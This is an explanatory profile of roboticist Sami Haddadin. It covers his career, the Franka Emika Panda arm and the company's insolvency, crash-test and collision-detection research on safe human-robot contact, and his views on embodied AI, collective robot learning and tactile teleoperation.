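# Sami Haddadin on robotics, European AI and AI regulation

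## Who is Sami Haddadin, and what has he built?

Sami Haddadin is a German electrical engineer and computer scientist who builds robots with a sense of touch. He co-founded Franka Emika, the Munich company whose Panda arm became common in robotics laboratories. From 2018 until January 2025 he directed the robotics institute of the Technical University of Munich (TUM), and since October 2024 he has worked at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. He also sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence from 2018 to 2020 and has chaired Bavaria's AI council. He argues for embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through a machine body, a position he reached through two decades of work on robot arms.

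### From the German Aerospace Center to Hannover

Haddadin started at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in 2005, while he was still a student in Munich. Leopoldina's *Professor Dr Sami Haddadin*, the member page of Germany's national academy of sciences, dates his time at DLR's robotics centre to 2005–2013 and lists three posts there: research associate, group leader and scientific coordinator. Much of his work in those years concerned what happens when a robot arm hits a person. RWTH Aachen University awarded him a doctorate in 2011 for a thesis on that theme, which his own *Bibliography* lists as *Towards Safe Robots: Approaching Asimov's 1st Law*. (The law, from Isaac Asimov's fiction, forbids a robot to injure a human being.)

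Haddadin also advised Willow Garage from 2011 to 2013. The Californian laboratory created the Robot Operating System (ROS), free software that much of academic robotics runs on. With Leigh Hochberg and others, he co-authored a 2012 paper in *Nature* in which people with tetraplegia used brain signals to reach and grasp with a robotic arm.

Haddadin held the chair of automatic control at Leibniz University Hannover from April 2014 to April 2018. He founded Kastanienbaum GmbH in 2012, KBee AG in 2014 and Franka Emika GmbH in 2016. In 2016 he also co-founded the "roboterfabrik", a robotics training programme that the university ran with the Hannover region.

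### Impedance control, tactile robots and cobots

A conventional industrial arm follows a path. Its controller compares each joint's measured angle with the commanded angle and drives the motor to remove the difference. If someone's hand is in the way, the controller detects only a growing position error and pushes harder. This is why factories put fences around such arms.

Impedance control makes the arm yield to contact like a spring and damper. In its simplest form the controller aims for a force

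F = K(x_d − x) − D·v

where x_d is the target position of the robot's hand, x its actual position, v its velocity, K the stiffness of the imaginary spring and D the strength of the damping. Suppose K is 500 newtons per metre and a person holds the hand 2 centimetres away from its target. The robot then pushes back with 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, and goes on pushing with 10 newtons for as long as the person holds it there. Engineers can also choose a different stiffness for each direction. A robot that puts a plug into a socket can press firmly along the plug's axis and give way sideways, so that the socket guides the plug in.

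With this method, the force on a surface depends on how far the surface lies from the target position, so a robot that must polish a part with constant pressure needs a second controller for the force itself. Haddadin has worked for years on combining the two controllers without making the arm unstable. His *Bibliography* lists a 2017 article in German that does this with "energy tanks", which track in software how much energy the controller may feed into the motion. It also lists a longer treatment from 2024, *Unified force-impedance control*, written with Erfan Shahriari.

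A tactile robot measures and controls contact forces finely enough to handle delicate parts and touch people. It doesn't need artificial skin; the Panda uses sensors in its joints. The Panda is also a "cobot" (collaborative robot), a broader commercial term for any robot that shares a workspace with people without a safety fence. Some cobots have no torque sensors and infer contact from the current in their motors, but friction in the gears makes this imprecise.

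### Franka Emika and the Panda arm

*Franka Emika Panda*, an unsigned company history, names Franka Emika's three founders as Sami Haddadin, Sven Parusel and Simon Haddadin, a medical doctor who became chief executive. The three won the 2017 German Future Prize, the federal president's award for technology and innovation. TUM's alumni profile *Sami Haddadin* (December 2017) credits the team with a robot that was sensitive, affordable and intuitive to use. Each of these qualities already existed separately. DLR had sensitive arms, and there were cheap arms too. The team's achievement was to put torque sensing into a product that an ordinary laboratory could buy.

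Franka Emika and NVIDIA's *Franka Emika AI Platform Main Specifications*, a fact sheet proposing a standard set-up for research on robot learning, lists the arm, hand and controller at €15,500 before tax. This was a promotional price in Europe for a robotics conference, valid until the end of June 2019, so it marks the low end of what buyers paid. A depth camera at €200 and a small computer at €1,349 brought the whole set-up to about €17,000.

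For that money the buyer got position, current and torque sensors in all seven joints. The torque sensors sit on the link side, beyond the gearbox, so they measure the torque that reaches the arm after friction losses. The controller calculates the torques required by the arm's own weight and motion, subtracts them from the measured values, and attributes the remainder to contact. The hand is cruder. It estimates grip force from motor current, and outside software cannot command it in real time.

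### Why laboratories bought it

The Panda's makers gave researchers access to the arm's low-level control. Many industrial arms accept target positions from outside software but don't give it access to the faster control loops. According to Franka Emika and NVIDIA, the Panda's interface exchanges data with the user's program 1,000 times a second and accepts torque commands for individual joints. At the same rate, it provides the quantities that a control engineer would otherwise have to identify by experiment: the arm's inertia, the forces that arise from its motion, its gravity load, and the Jacobian, the matrix that relates joint motion to hand motion.

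A doctoral student with a new impedance controller could read the arm's state, compute the force F from the formula above, convert it into seven joint torques with the Jacobian, correct for the arm's dynamics and send the result back within a millisecond. Someone with no interest in control theory could ignore this layer and work through ROS or MATLAB.

In *The Franka Emika Robot* (2024), Haddadin calls the arm a "well-adopted reference platform" for research in machine learning, manipulation and human-robot interaction. His reasons include its affordability, torque interface and precise models. A person can also guide the arm through a task by hand, which suits laboratories that train robots from demonstrations. An earlier article by Haddadin, Parusel and colleagues, *The Franka Emika robot* (2022), presented the arm to researchers and teachers in similar terms. The 2024 survey analyses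 five years of use in laboratories worldwide, but in both articles Haddadin is describing his own invention, so independent evidence of adoption carries more weight.

Laboratories that want to reuse shared training data, or compare their results with those of others, now have a reason to own a Panda that has little to do with the arm's original merits. DROID, a collection of about 76,000 robot movements across hundreds of scenes and tasks, was recorded on a standardised Panda set-up. Sacra's *Franka Installed Base Fuels Research* explains that recordings from identical hardware combine easily into one training corpus. Sacra writes for investors and was arguing for the commercial value of the installed base, but DROID's use of the Panda does not depend on that argument. The Panda is also among the major platforms in Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from 22 types of robot.

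### Insolvency and sale

Franka Emika was popular among researchers but still became insolvent. Crowe (2023) reported the filing in the trade press on 1 September 2023, in *Cobot arm maker Franka Emika files for insolvency*. The company announced that state insolvency benefits would cover the wages of its more than 100 employees through October, and that with a new investor it could double the previous year's turnover in the short term. If that forecast was realistic, the company lacked capital more than customers, but it was also trying to attract buyers.

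The buyer, Munich competitor Agile Robots (2023), announced on 2 November that it was taking over the business and its roughly 100 employees after approval by the creditors' committee. It did not disclose the price. According to Automation Expo's *Franka Emika robotics company sold to competitor Agile Robots*, the newspaper *Handelsblatt* put the price at €28.5 million, and the losing bidders were the investment company Schoeller and the robot maker Neura Robotics.

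Munich Startup relayed a further *Handelsblatt* report that Franka Emika had sold the rights to about 700 patents only weeks before it filed for insolvency. At the time of the takeover, the insolvency administrator was trying to reverse that sale, and shareholders had obtained preliminary injunctions against it. The business continued, and on 20 November it took the name Franka Robotics, as Odeh (2023) announced in *Franka Emika renames to Franka Robotics GmbH*.

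Sami Haddadin's technical contribution to the company is well documented. The German patent office, for instance, counted his 2015 patent for a tactile robot among the 41 most influential in the country's history. His responsibility for the company's finances is less clear. Leopoldina lists him as founder in 2016 but gives him no later post there, and he held a university chair throughout the company's existence. Simon Haddadin managed it day to day as chief executive.

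### The Munich institute

TUM brought Haddadin back to Munich in April 2018 as founding director of the Munich School of Robotics and Machine Intelligence (MSRM), which later became the Munich Institute of Robotics and Machine Intelligence (MIRMI). He was also its executive director and held TUM's chair of Robotics and Systems Intelligence. The institute was meant to combine perception, AI planning, control and robot building, which universities tend to spread over separate departments. Haddadin calls this combination "machine intelligence". TUM describes a research programme that ranged from robot arms and flying robots to prostheses and exoskeletons, with the workings of the human body as a common reference.

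Much of the institute's public profile came from two large "lighthouse" initiatives, and Leopoldina lists Haddadin as principal investigator of both. Geriatronics (2018–2025) developed robot assistants for old people, including one named GARMI. KI.FABRIK Bayern (2020–2025), whose name means "AI factory", applied learning robots to manufacturing, aiming for a plant that could switch quickly from one product to another. Haddadin was also a principal investigator on EU-funded projects about agile production, electronic waste recycling and robots that handle goods in logistics, and in a cluster funded by the German Research Foundation that studied the "tactile internet", the transmission of touch over networks.

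MBZUAI's *Sami Haddadin*, a profile by his present employer, calls MIRMI Europe's largest centre of robotics and machine intelligence and says it ranked first in robotics on the website CSRankings. That site ranks whole universities by their professors' papers at selected conferences, so the first place reflects the combined work of TUM's roboticists, some of whom had built their groups before MIRMI existed. Haddadin can fairly claim to have founded the institute and led it for almost seven years, but its research output was the work of many professors.

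His connection with the Robotics Institute Germany is looser. TUM coordinates this national network of robotics research centres, which the federal research ministry began to fund in 2024. Haddadin was still director of MIRMI when the network started, but he left TUM within months, and Leopoldina's long list of his posts and grants includes no office in the network, so it would be wrong to count it among the institutions he built.

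### Abu Dhabi

MBZUAI is an AI research university that began with only graduate students. Haddadin was appointed there in early October 2024, two weeks before Al Khawaldeh (2024) reported it on 22 October in *MBZUAI researcher outlines AI's leap from digital to physical realm*. He held the new post for about three months before his time at TUM formally ended. A release carried by Zawya (2024) introduced him as both vice president for research and professor of robotics. As vice president, according to MBZUAI (2024), he oversaw the university's entire research agenda, including the transfer of results to industry.

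He still had both titles in October 2025, when MBZUAI quoted him on a new collaboration with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By July 2026, the university's listings no longer included the vice-presidency. MBZUAI's *Robotics Research Department* page listed him only as professor of robotics. It gave a colleague's title of vice provost in full, so his was probably not just shortened.

Haddadin's most recent title is professor and Chief Scientist for the Agentic Robotics Lab, which MBZUAI (2026) used in an announcement of 19 August 2026. The same announcement names another professor, Carlos Bustamante, as acting director of research translation, which was part of Haddadin's brief in 2024. So he appears to have given up the vice-presidency between October 2025 and July 2026 and moved from running the university's research to leading the science of one laboratory. The announcement gives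 no date or reason for the change. Leopoldina's page still lists him as vice-president and wrongly dates the post from 2025 instead of 2024.

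## How does he think robots can be made safe around people?

Haddadin treats robot safety as a problem of biomechanics. He asks how much force, pressure or energy a body part can take before it is injured, then looks for speed limits and reflexes that keep the robot below that threshold. His book *Towards Safe Robots* (2014) has chapters on biomechanics and forensics, crash-testing, sharp contact, and new robot standards.

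The subtitle, *Approaching Asimov's 1st Law*, refers to a law broader than Haddadin's research. Asimov's law forbids a robot to injure a person or, by doing nothing, to let a person come to harm. Haddadin works on the first half, and only on injuries from physical contact. This narrower focus makes the law testable, because a laboratory can measure head acceleration, chest compression or the depth of a cut. But a care robot that stands by while someone chokes has broken Asimov's law without touching anyone, and a crash test would not detect that. As Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a robot can trivially meet contact limits by staying switched off. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Towards Safe Robots*, called the thesis interesting engineering and its reference to Asimov a "marketing gimmick". That is harsh, but the research is about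 mechanics.

### Crash tests with dummies

Roboticists had few injury data of their own, so they borrowed a measure from the car industry. The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) takes the acceleration of the head during an impact and computes

HIC = max (t₂ − t₁) · ā^2.5

where ā is the average acceleration between the times t₁ and t₂, in multiples of gravity, and the maximum runs over all short intervals within the impact. Two influential papers of 2004 had put in the acceleration in metres per second squared instead. Because of the exponent, that mistake inflates the score about 300 times. Haddadin and his DLR colleagues corrected it in 2007 and went on to measure real impacts.

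In *Requirements for Safe Robots* (2009), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger describe driving DLR's 14-kilogram Lightweight Robot III into a standard frontal-crash dummy at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. They ran the tests at the crash-test centre of the German automobile club ADAC. Every score for head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the band that Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, colours green. The team then used a simplified dummy head to test three KUKA industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms. At 3.7 metres per second, the heaviest reached a Head Injury Criterion score of 246, corresponding to a 3.6% chance of serious injury. At 2 metres per second, the chance was at most about 0.15%.

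It seems odd that a robot of more than two tonnes should do so little. The explanation is a model with two masses and a spring between them, in which the peak force is

F = v·√(μk), with μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Here v is the impact speed, k the contact stiffness, m_H the mass of the body part, and m_R the robot's "reflected mass", the inertia a person would feel at the point of contact. The reduced mass μ cannot exceed m_H, however heavy the robot is. Against a human head, a reflected mass of about 17 kilograms produces 90% of the greatest possible force. Beyond that only speed matters, so a collision with a huge robot at 2 metres per second is much like running into a wall at that speed.

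A volunteer also let the lightweight arm strike his chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 metres per second and his head at up to 1.5, without injury. One volunteer is weak evidence, and HIC is a crude measure for this purpose. Its designers wanted to distinguish life-threatening car crashes from survivable ones, and a broken cheekbone hardly affects it. When Haddadin and colleagues simulated facial fractures with the stiffest bone data they could find, a heavy robot could break most facial bones at 0.5 to 1 metre per second. Their well-known result is that a free blunt blow to the head at up to 2 metres per second is very unlikely to threaten life, whatever the robot weighs, but such a blow could still do considerable harm.

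The tests also showed that a quick reaction does not soften such a blow. The contact with the head lasts 6 to 10 milliseconds, and the force peak is almost over before the torque in the robot's joints begins to rise. Even when an accelerometer at the point of impact triggered the reaction, the motors could not remove the kinetic energy in time. Soft padding helped, but without it the robot has to be light enough, or moving slowly enough, when it makes contact.

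### Why clamping is worse

A head that is free to move recoils, and this limits the force. A head pinned against a wall cannot recoil. In the formula above, m_H then becomes effectively infinite, μ equals the robot's full reflected mass, and the force keeps growing with the weight of the robot. Haddadin and colleagues simulated this case for an impact at 2 metres per second, using measurements from the real robots:

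| Robot | Weight | Reflected mass | Force on clamped upper jaw | Force on clamped forehead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLR Lightweight Robot III | 14 kg | 4 kg | 1.2 kN | 3.5 kN |
| KUKA KR3 | 54 kg | 12 kg | 2.2 kN | 6.9 kN |
| KUKA KR6 | 235 kg | 67 kg | 5.1 kN | 16.3 kN |
| KUKA KR500 | 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 23.6 kN | 86.3 kN |

The upper jaw breaks at about 0.66 kilonewtons, so all four robots would break it. All except the lightweight arm would also break the forehead, and at 1 metre per second that arm would not break the jaw either. These forces are simulated, and the model is not valid after a bone breaks, when the injury may get worse.

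Clamping can be dangerous even at very low speed. When an arm is almost fully stretched, a small torque at the elbow produces a very large force along the arm. In theory, the lightweight robot could break a clamped upper jaw from any contact within 27 centimetres of full stretch. Here a quick reaction does help, because the force builds up slowly. With collision detection set to trigger at a tenth of the maximum joint torque, the dangerous range shrank to about 2 centimetres. Clamping is also common. Haddadin and colleagues cite a report by the American union United Auto Workers in which most injuries from robots involved a trapped body part.

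### From a force limit to a speed limit

At the time of the crash tests, the standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, allowed people to work with a robot if its speed stayed below 0.25 metres per second, its power below 80 watts or its static force below 150 newtons. Haddadin and colleagues objected that these numbers had no basis in biomechanics. They thought the limits were more than ten times too strict for blunt impacts but too lenient for some sharp tools.

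In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) replaced the single set of numbers with limits for each region of the body in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 keeps these limits unchanged. The limits are based on when pain begins, which is well before injury. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. The limits also draw on earlier recommendations from German accident insurers. For contacts shorter than half a second, the standard allows at least twice as much force as for a sustained push.

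To turn a force into a speed, the standard uses the same two masses and spring. The energy that goes into compressing the tissue is ½μv², and a spring under the force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives

v = F / √(μk)

Suppose an arm with a reflected mass of 4 kilograms, like DLR's robot in the crash tests, strikes a free hand. ISO/TS 15066 gives the hand a mass of 0.6 kilograms, a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 140 newtons, which doubles to 280 for a short impact. The reduced mass is 4 × 0.6 / 4.6 = 0.52 kilograms, so the highest permissible speed is 280 / √(0.52 × 75,000), or about 1.4 metres per second. For the chest (40 kilograms, 25,000 newtons per metre and the same 280-newton limit), the highest speed is 0.93 metres per second. If the hand lies flat on a table and can't recoil, the reduced mass rises to 4 kilograms and the force reaches 280 newtons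 at 0.51 metres per second. The force must also fall to 140 newtons within half a second. A separate limit on pressure lowers the permissible force when the contact area is small.

The free-hand figure is more than five times the old limit of 0.25, and Haddadin had pushed for a change in that direction. His influence on the change is harder to show. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues recommended standard crash-test procedures for robots in *The "DLR Crash Report"* (2009), and the 2014 book has a chapter on new standards. The speed formula is also the force formula of his 2009 paper solved for v, but any committee could have derived it from elementary mechanics. Zanella and colleagues trace the force limits to Mainz and the insurers. The limits are also based on pain, whereas his own work is about injury. The documents show that he criticized the old standard and made proposals for a new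 one, but not that a committee adopted his numbers.

### Edges, corners and skin

A limit for blunt contact is of little use for a robot that holds a screwdriver. In *On making robots understand safety* (2012), Haddadin and a group of engineers and physicians related the mass, speed and shape of an impacting object to the injury it causes, described in medical terms. They then built this knowledge into a "motion supervisor". For each point on the robot that could strike someone, the supervisor calculates the reflected mass in the direction of motion, which changes with the arm's posture. It looks up the speed at which that mass, with that shape, begins to cause injury, and slows the robot down if necessary. An arm can therefore move quickly with a rounded gripper but has to slow down when it picks up a blade.

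Such a supervisor is limited by its injury data, which are still scarce for edges and points. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), with Haddadin as last author, set out to supply these data for the hand and fingers, the parts that robots are most likely to hit. The team hung pig's feet from one pendulum, weighted to represent either a forearm with its hand or a whole arm, and swung a second pendulum, representing the robot, into them. The second pendulum carried an aluminium wedge, an edge or a thin sheet, had an effective mass between 1.4 and 9.5 kilograms, and struck at 1, 1.5 or 2 metres per second.

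Earlier experiments had covered only perpendicular blows, but in these 1,080 tests the impactor struck at an angle and slid along the skin. The team counted 80 skin cuts and 6 tendon injuries at 70 degrees, and 27 cuts and one tendon injury at 45 degrees, though abrasions rose from 19 to 31. The angled blows also did less damage than the perpendicular ones in the earlier data. A designer who works from perpendicular impacts therefore errs on the safe side when the hand is free to move.

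Kirschner and colleagues recalculated all the results as kinetic energy, ½mv², because a controller can limit a robot's energy directly. For each type of injury, they set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the energies that had caused it, so about one in twenty of the recorded injuries happened below it. Pig skin is also an imperfect substitute for human skin. It is between 1 and 6 millimetres thick, compared with about 2.3 millimetres on the back of a human hand, and tests on thawed tissue cannot measure pain.

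### How a robot notices a collision

All these limits apply before contact. Once the robot has touched someone, it needs to detect the contact and react. In *Robot Collisions*, Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017) divide a collision into seven phases. Before contact, the robot tries to avoid the person or at least soften the impact. It then detects the collision, locates it on its body, and identifies the direction and strength of the force. Next it classifies the contact, for instance as accidental or intentional, and reacts. Finally, it decides whether to resume its task.

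The best of the detection methods in the survey needs no sensitive skin. It works from the robot's momentum. For an arm with n joints, Newton's laws give

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ + τ_ext

The vector q holds the joint angles, q̇ their velocities and q̈ their accelerations. M(q) is the inertia matrix, C(q, q̇)q̇ is the sum of the centrifugal and Coriolis torques, and g(q) is the torque due to gravity. On the right, τ is the torque from the drives and τ_ext is the torque that outside contact adds at each joint. The equation leaves out friction for now.

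One could solve this equation for τ_ext directly, but that requires the accelerations. Robots usually measure only positions, and differentiating a position twice amplifies the noise badly. The generalised momentum

p = M(q)q̇

needs only velocities. Its rate of change follows from the equation of motion and from the identity Ṁ = C + Cᵀ, where ᵀ marks the transpose of a matrix:

ṗ = τ + τ_ext + C(q, q̇)ᵀq̇ − g(q)

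The controller knows every term on the right except τ_ext. It can therefore predict the momentum that the arm should have without any contact and compare this with the actual momentum. The difference drives a signal r, called the residual, with one component for each joint:

r(t) = K [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ + Cᵀq̇ − g + r) ds ]

K is a diagonal matrix of positive gains that the engineer chooses (it has nothing to do with the spring stiffness K of impedance control), and s is the time variable of the integral. Differentiating this expression and inserting ṗ cancels everything except

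ṙ = K(τ_ext − r)

So r follows the external torque with a short lag. Without contact, it stays at zero. If a contact suddenly adds a constant torque, r rises towards that torque and reaches 63% of it after a time of 1/K. This method also works when the robot is standing still, while a simpler method based on energy does not.

The pattern of the residual also shows where the contact is. A push on the fourth link of an arm can load only joints 1 to 4, so the last joint with a non-zero residual identifies the link. In one experiment, Haddadin and colleagues placed a one-kilogram weight at different points on a robot's hand, and the robot located it to within about 1.2 centimetres.

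### Why the detector needs a threshold

In a real robot r is never exactly zero. The sensors are noisy, and the inertia matrix in the software differs a little from the true one, perhaps because the gripper is holding something heavier than expected. Friction in the gears also looks like an outside torque, unless the robot measures torque beyond the gearbox, as DLR's arms and the Panda do. The engineer therefore runs the robot for a while without contact, records the largest residual at each joint, adds a safety margin and counts only larger values as collisions. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but makes gentle contacts easier to miss.

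In another of the survey's experiments, the threshold was 5% of each joint's maximum torque, or 9 newton-metres at the two strongest joints. That is equivalent to a push of 18 newtons half a metre from the axis. This threshold caused no false alarms anywhere in the workspace. When a person blocked the moving arm by hand at the fourth link, the residuals of joints 2 and 4 crossed their thresholds, and the arm stopped in about 200 milliseconds.

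The gain K involves a similar compromise. In simulation, nearly immediate detection needed a gain of at least 500 per second, but noise and model errors limited the gain on the real robot to between 25 and 75. At 50 per second, a sudden torque of 10 newton-metres takes about 10 milliseconds to push r past a threshold of 4. In a test with a crash dummy's head, the robot registered the impact about 5 milliseconds after the force began to rise, halfway through the contact. This agrees with the 2009 tests, which showed that detection comes too late for a hard, fast blow but is valuable against clamping and slow pushes. A speed cap is therefore used to limit the force of the impact, and detection to limit the harm that follows.

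Haddadin's influence on products is much easier to document than his influence on standards. According to the survey, the momentum method went into KUKA's LBR robots and Franka Emika's arm. Haddadin had founded Franka Emika but had no such tie to KUKA.

### Reflexes and "robot pain"

How a robot should respond to a collision depends on the contact. Stopping is not always safe, because a stopped arm may hold a person against a table. The robot might instead retreat, go limp or carry on more gently. *Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues including Haddadin, proposes a framework for choosing and adjusting such reflexes so that the robot avoids harm and can still return to its task.

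Johannes Kuehn and Haddadin based an earlier version of this idea on human physiology in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System* (2017). Their controller converts signals from a touch sensor into a "pain" level, which it uses to adjust an impedance controller's target position, stiffness and additional torque. After light pain, the arm draws back smoothly until the contact ends and then returns. After moderate pain, it withdraws faster and further. At the severe level, it becomes passive and waits for help, because moving could worsen any damage. They tried the scheme on a KUKA lightweight arm with an artificial fingertip.

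Pain in this system is a number that the software computes from a contact, although the paper's full title refers to teaching robots "how to feel pain". Kuehn and Haddadin based the grading on research into human pain and did not claim that the robot experiences anything. The reflex mainly protects the robot. A person benefits when the robot withdraws from a contact that would hurt both of them, but a contact that barely threatens a metal arm may still hurt a soft cheek, so the pain level cannot replace the injury data.

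The robot detects collisions and reacts to them in the lowest layer of its control, which runs a thousand times a second. Haddadin and colleagues acknowledge in the survey that deciding what to do next, the last phase of a collision, requires knowledge of the surroundings and reasoning that this layer lacks. Doing the task correctly also requires such knowledge and reasoning. For example, a robot can gently hand a patient the wrong tablets while staying within every limit on force, energy and speed.

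## Why does he think AI needs a body?

A robot that brings a patient the right tablets has to read a label, plan a route through the room and control the force in its fingers. Haddadin complains that researchers have worked on these abilities separately, and that the software has advanced much further than the machines. *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter by Haddadin and Knobbe from about 2020, describes homes with robot vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and drones but no robot arms. The arms had stayed in factories because they were unsafe around people and took too long to program for each task.

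This argument is about usefulness and doesn't depend on the philosophical claim that a mind needs a body. Haddadin also has a scientific motive. *Munich School of Robotics and Machine Intelligence* (2019), an article in TUM's research magazine *Faszination Forschung*, gives his motto as "understanding means rebuilding". He reasons that if a machine modelled on people performs about as well as they do, its builders have probably understood something essential about people. That inference is weak on its own, since a pocket calculator matches people at arithmetic without showing how they do sums.

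### AI that knows its body

As a remedy, Haddadin and Knobbe propose machine intelligence, the combined discipline behind Haddadin's Munich institute. Every part of the discipline uses control and machine learning. Its long-term goal is "embodiment-aware" AI, which models its own body as well as its surroundings and adapts its control to that body.

For example, if a robot arm holds a 2-kilogram pan half a metre from one of its joints, the pan adds about 10 newton-metres of torque there. That exceeds the 9-newton-metre collision threshold described above, so a robot with a fixed model of its own weight might mistake the pan's weight for contact with a person. If the software updates its model when the arm picks something up, it can tell the two apart.

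Haddadin and Knobbe point to a 2018 method by Díaz Ledezma and Haddadin for learning such a model. It builds basic laws of motion and the balance of forces into a neural network, which then learns the structure and dynamics of a particular humanoid body. Haddadin and Knobbe call this "the first step toward machines able to learn self-awareness", a grand phrase for a method that estimates a machine's mechanical properties from its movements.

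In *Tactile robots*, the abstract of a talk at MBZUAI, Haddadin (2022) says he wants robots to develop their own blueprint, including how their parts connect, and reports first steps towards machines that adapt when their bodies change. At the DLD conference in Munich in January 2023, he called manipulation and locomotion "almost holy grails of AI" (quoted in DLD's *Good or Evil?*).

The chapter also promotes the products of Haddadin's own company, Franka Emika. Haddadin and Knobbe call its Panda arm the first "sensitive, networked, cost-effective and adaptive tactile robot" and write that its design guarantees safe collaboration. No arm can guarantee that if it may be holding a blade. They also compare six existing service robots with GARMI, an elder-care robot that Franka Emika was still developing. They list far more abilities for GARMI than for any of the others, but most of these were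 still only planned.

### Robots that learn from one another

In collective learning, a robot that masters a task adds what it learned to a shared pool, and other robots start from that knowledge when they face a similar task. Haddadin and Knobbe expected this to cut the time needed to learn a complex task from weeks to hours or even minutes.

In Haddadin's 2019 test case, a robot used the torque sensors in its joints to learn to insert keys into various keyholes and open the lock. According to Faszination Forschung, none of six attempts succeeded in the first round, but five of six did after the robot had learned through the collective system. If the chance of success had been the same in both rounds, all five successes would have fallen in the second round less than 1% of the time, so the improvement was very probably real. It is unclear how much of it came from sharing, because the magazine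 gives no result for a robot that spent the same time practising alone.

Haddadin nevertheless told the magazine that a few thousand networked robots would be able to learn the skills of toddlers within a very short time, without huge computers or elaborate big-data algorithms. Six years later, MBZUAI's *Tools of the trade* (2025), an article about his research, still listed turning a door handle among the tasks that robots struggled to learn and most people master in early childhood. The forecast had no date and assumed a network of thousands, so this doesn't refute it. But the largest network in the 2020 chapter had only 37 arms, and it demonstrated remote control, not learning.

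### Tactile Skills

Haddadin's most developed attempt to teach robots without big data is Tactile Skills. *A process-centric manipulation taxonomy* (Johannsmeier, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with Haddadin as last author, describes the approach. The team modelled it on vocational training. Germany has standard curricula for more than 130 technical apprenticeships and about 34,000 industrial norms, which set out how to join, cut or bend things. The team wants to write a similar curriculum for robots, which don't yet have one.

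A process expert, such as a technician, first describes the job in a fixed format. For plugging in an Ethernet cable, the description names the plug, the socket and a position to approach from. The robot may start once it grips the plug firmly, must stop if it loses the plug, and has succeeded when the plug is in the socket. The description also gives the order of the steps.

A taxonomy with four levels then leads from this description to a suitable control program:

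| Level | What it specifies | Programs left for the Ethernet plug |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | How the contact force should change over time | 11 |
| Class | The spatial relations and the conditions for starting, stopping and success | 5 |
| Subclass | The steps of the process | 3 |
| Instance | The particular object and task | 1 |

At the last level, the team picks the program with the fewest adjustable numbers, because it is the easiest to tune. People still make this choice by hand, though Johannsmeier and colleagues think software could do it.

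The program for the plug moves the robot to the approach position, lowers the plug until the contact force passes a threshold, and then pushes with constant force while tracing small loops to overcome friction. The controller extends the impedance control described earlier:

F = f_d + K(x_d − x) + D(v_d − v)

The new term f_d is the force that keeps pressing the plug in, and v_d is the intended velocity.

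The robot only has to learn the numbers, including the stiffness K and the damping D. The learning algorithm tries a set of values on the real robot, measures the result and proposes another set, for 200 trials. It first spreads its trials evenly over the permitted range, then concentrates on regions that have worked and filters out values that resemble earlier failures. So the expert supplies the goal and the steps, robotics engineers supply the form of the motion, and the algorithm tunes the values.

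### How well the skills worked

The team built 28 skills on a Franka Emika arm and ran each 50 times. Where appropriate, they shifted the target position at random to imitate the disturbances of a factory. They optimised the skills for speed and, separately, for low contact torque, a measure of how gently the robot works. These are six of the results:

| Task | Success, tuned for speed | Average time | Success, tuned for gentleness |
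|---|---|---|---|
| Insert Ethernet plug | 100% | 1.04 s | 100% |
| Insert cylinder | 94% | 1.76 s | 92% |
| Turn key | 95% | 0.71 s | 100% |
| Cut cloth | 100% | 1.75 s | 100% |
| Move lever | 100% | 1.33 s | 86% |
| Swipe on tablet | 100% | 1.40 s | 66% |

With the speed settings, 25 of the 28 skills succeeded every time. The gentle settings did worse on a few tasks, perhaps because a very light swipe sometimes fails to register. The robot also assembled a gripping mechanism for bottle-filling plants, which took eight steps and required tolerances below a tenth of a millimetre. It succeeded in all 50 runs, each taking 100 seconds.

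These are strong results for a narrow kind of work. People had taught the robot its target positions by hand, and the shape of the gripper held each object firmly. Johannsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet handle objects that slip or shift in the gripper. MBZUAI's press release *New Physical AI-Framework Enables Rapid Learning of Complex Skills in Robotics* (2025) says that operators without deep robotics expertise can deploy the system, but a robotics expert still has to design the programs for new classes of task.

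It is also unclear how much of the success came from learning. An expert tuned some of the skills by hand. Fully optimising every skill for both speed and gentleness would have taken more than 10,000 trials, but the entire study took about 6,000, including the final tests, which suggests that many skills never had a full learning run.

The team compared their approach with only one other method, DDPG, a 2015 method in which a neural network learns by trial and error. They compared success rates and speed on only one task, inserting the cylinder, and estimated that their approach needs about a tenth of the energy. MBZUAI described this as "up to 1,000 times" better energy efficiency than common reinforcement learning methods, a figure that does not appear in the paper's text. The team also disclosed that Haddadin was a minority shareholder in Franka Emika GmbH, the company behind the test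 robot.

### Touch over a network

Haddadin also wants people to work through a distant robot body. In the Tactile Internet, which he and two colleagues described in a 2019 article, networks carry touch and force as well as sound and pictures. When an operator moves a handheld device or a second robot arm, the distant robot copies the movement, and the operator's hand feels the forces acting on the robot.

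Delay is the main difficulty in operating a robot remotely. At Abu Dhabi's Aletihad Forum on 21 October 2024, Haddadin described a doctor in Munich examining a patient through a robot in Abu Dhabi, as Al Khawaldeh reported. The cities are about 4,600 kilometres apart, so a signal in optical fibre needs at least 46 milliseconds for the round trip. If the doctor lowers the robot's hand at 5 centimetres per second and the robot has a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the target position is 2.3 millimetres past the skin by the time the doctor feels the contact, and the force is a little over 1 newton. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the force reaches 5 newtons. Neither force is dangerous, but late feedback makes delicate work harder, and it can make the operator and the robot overcorrect in turn until the hand oscillates.

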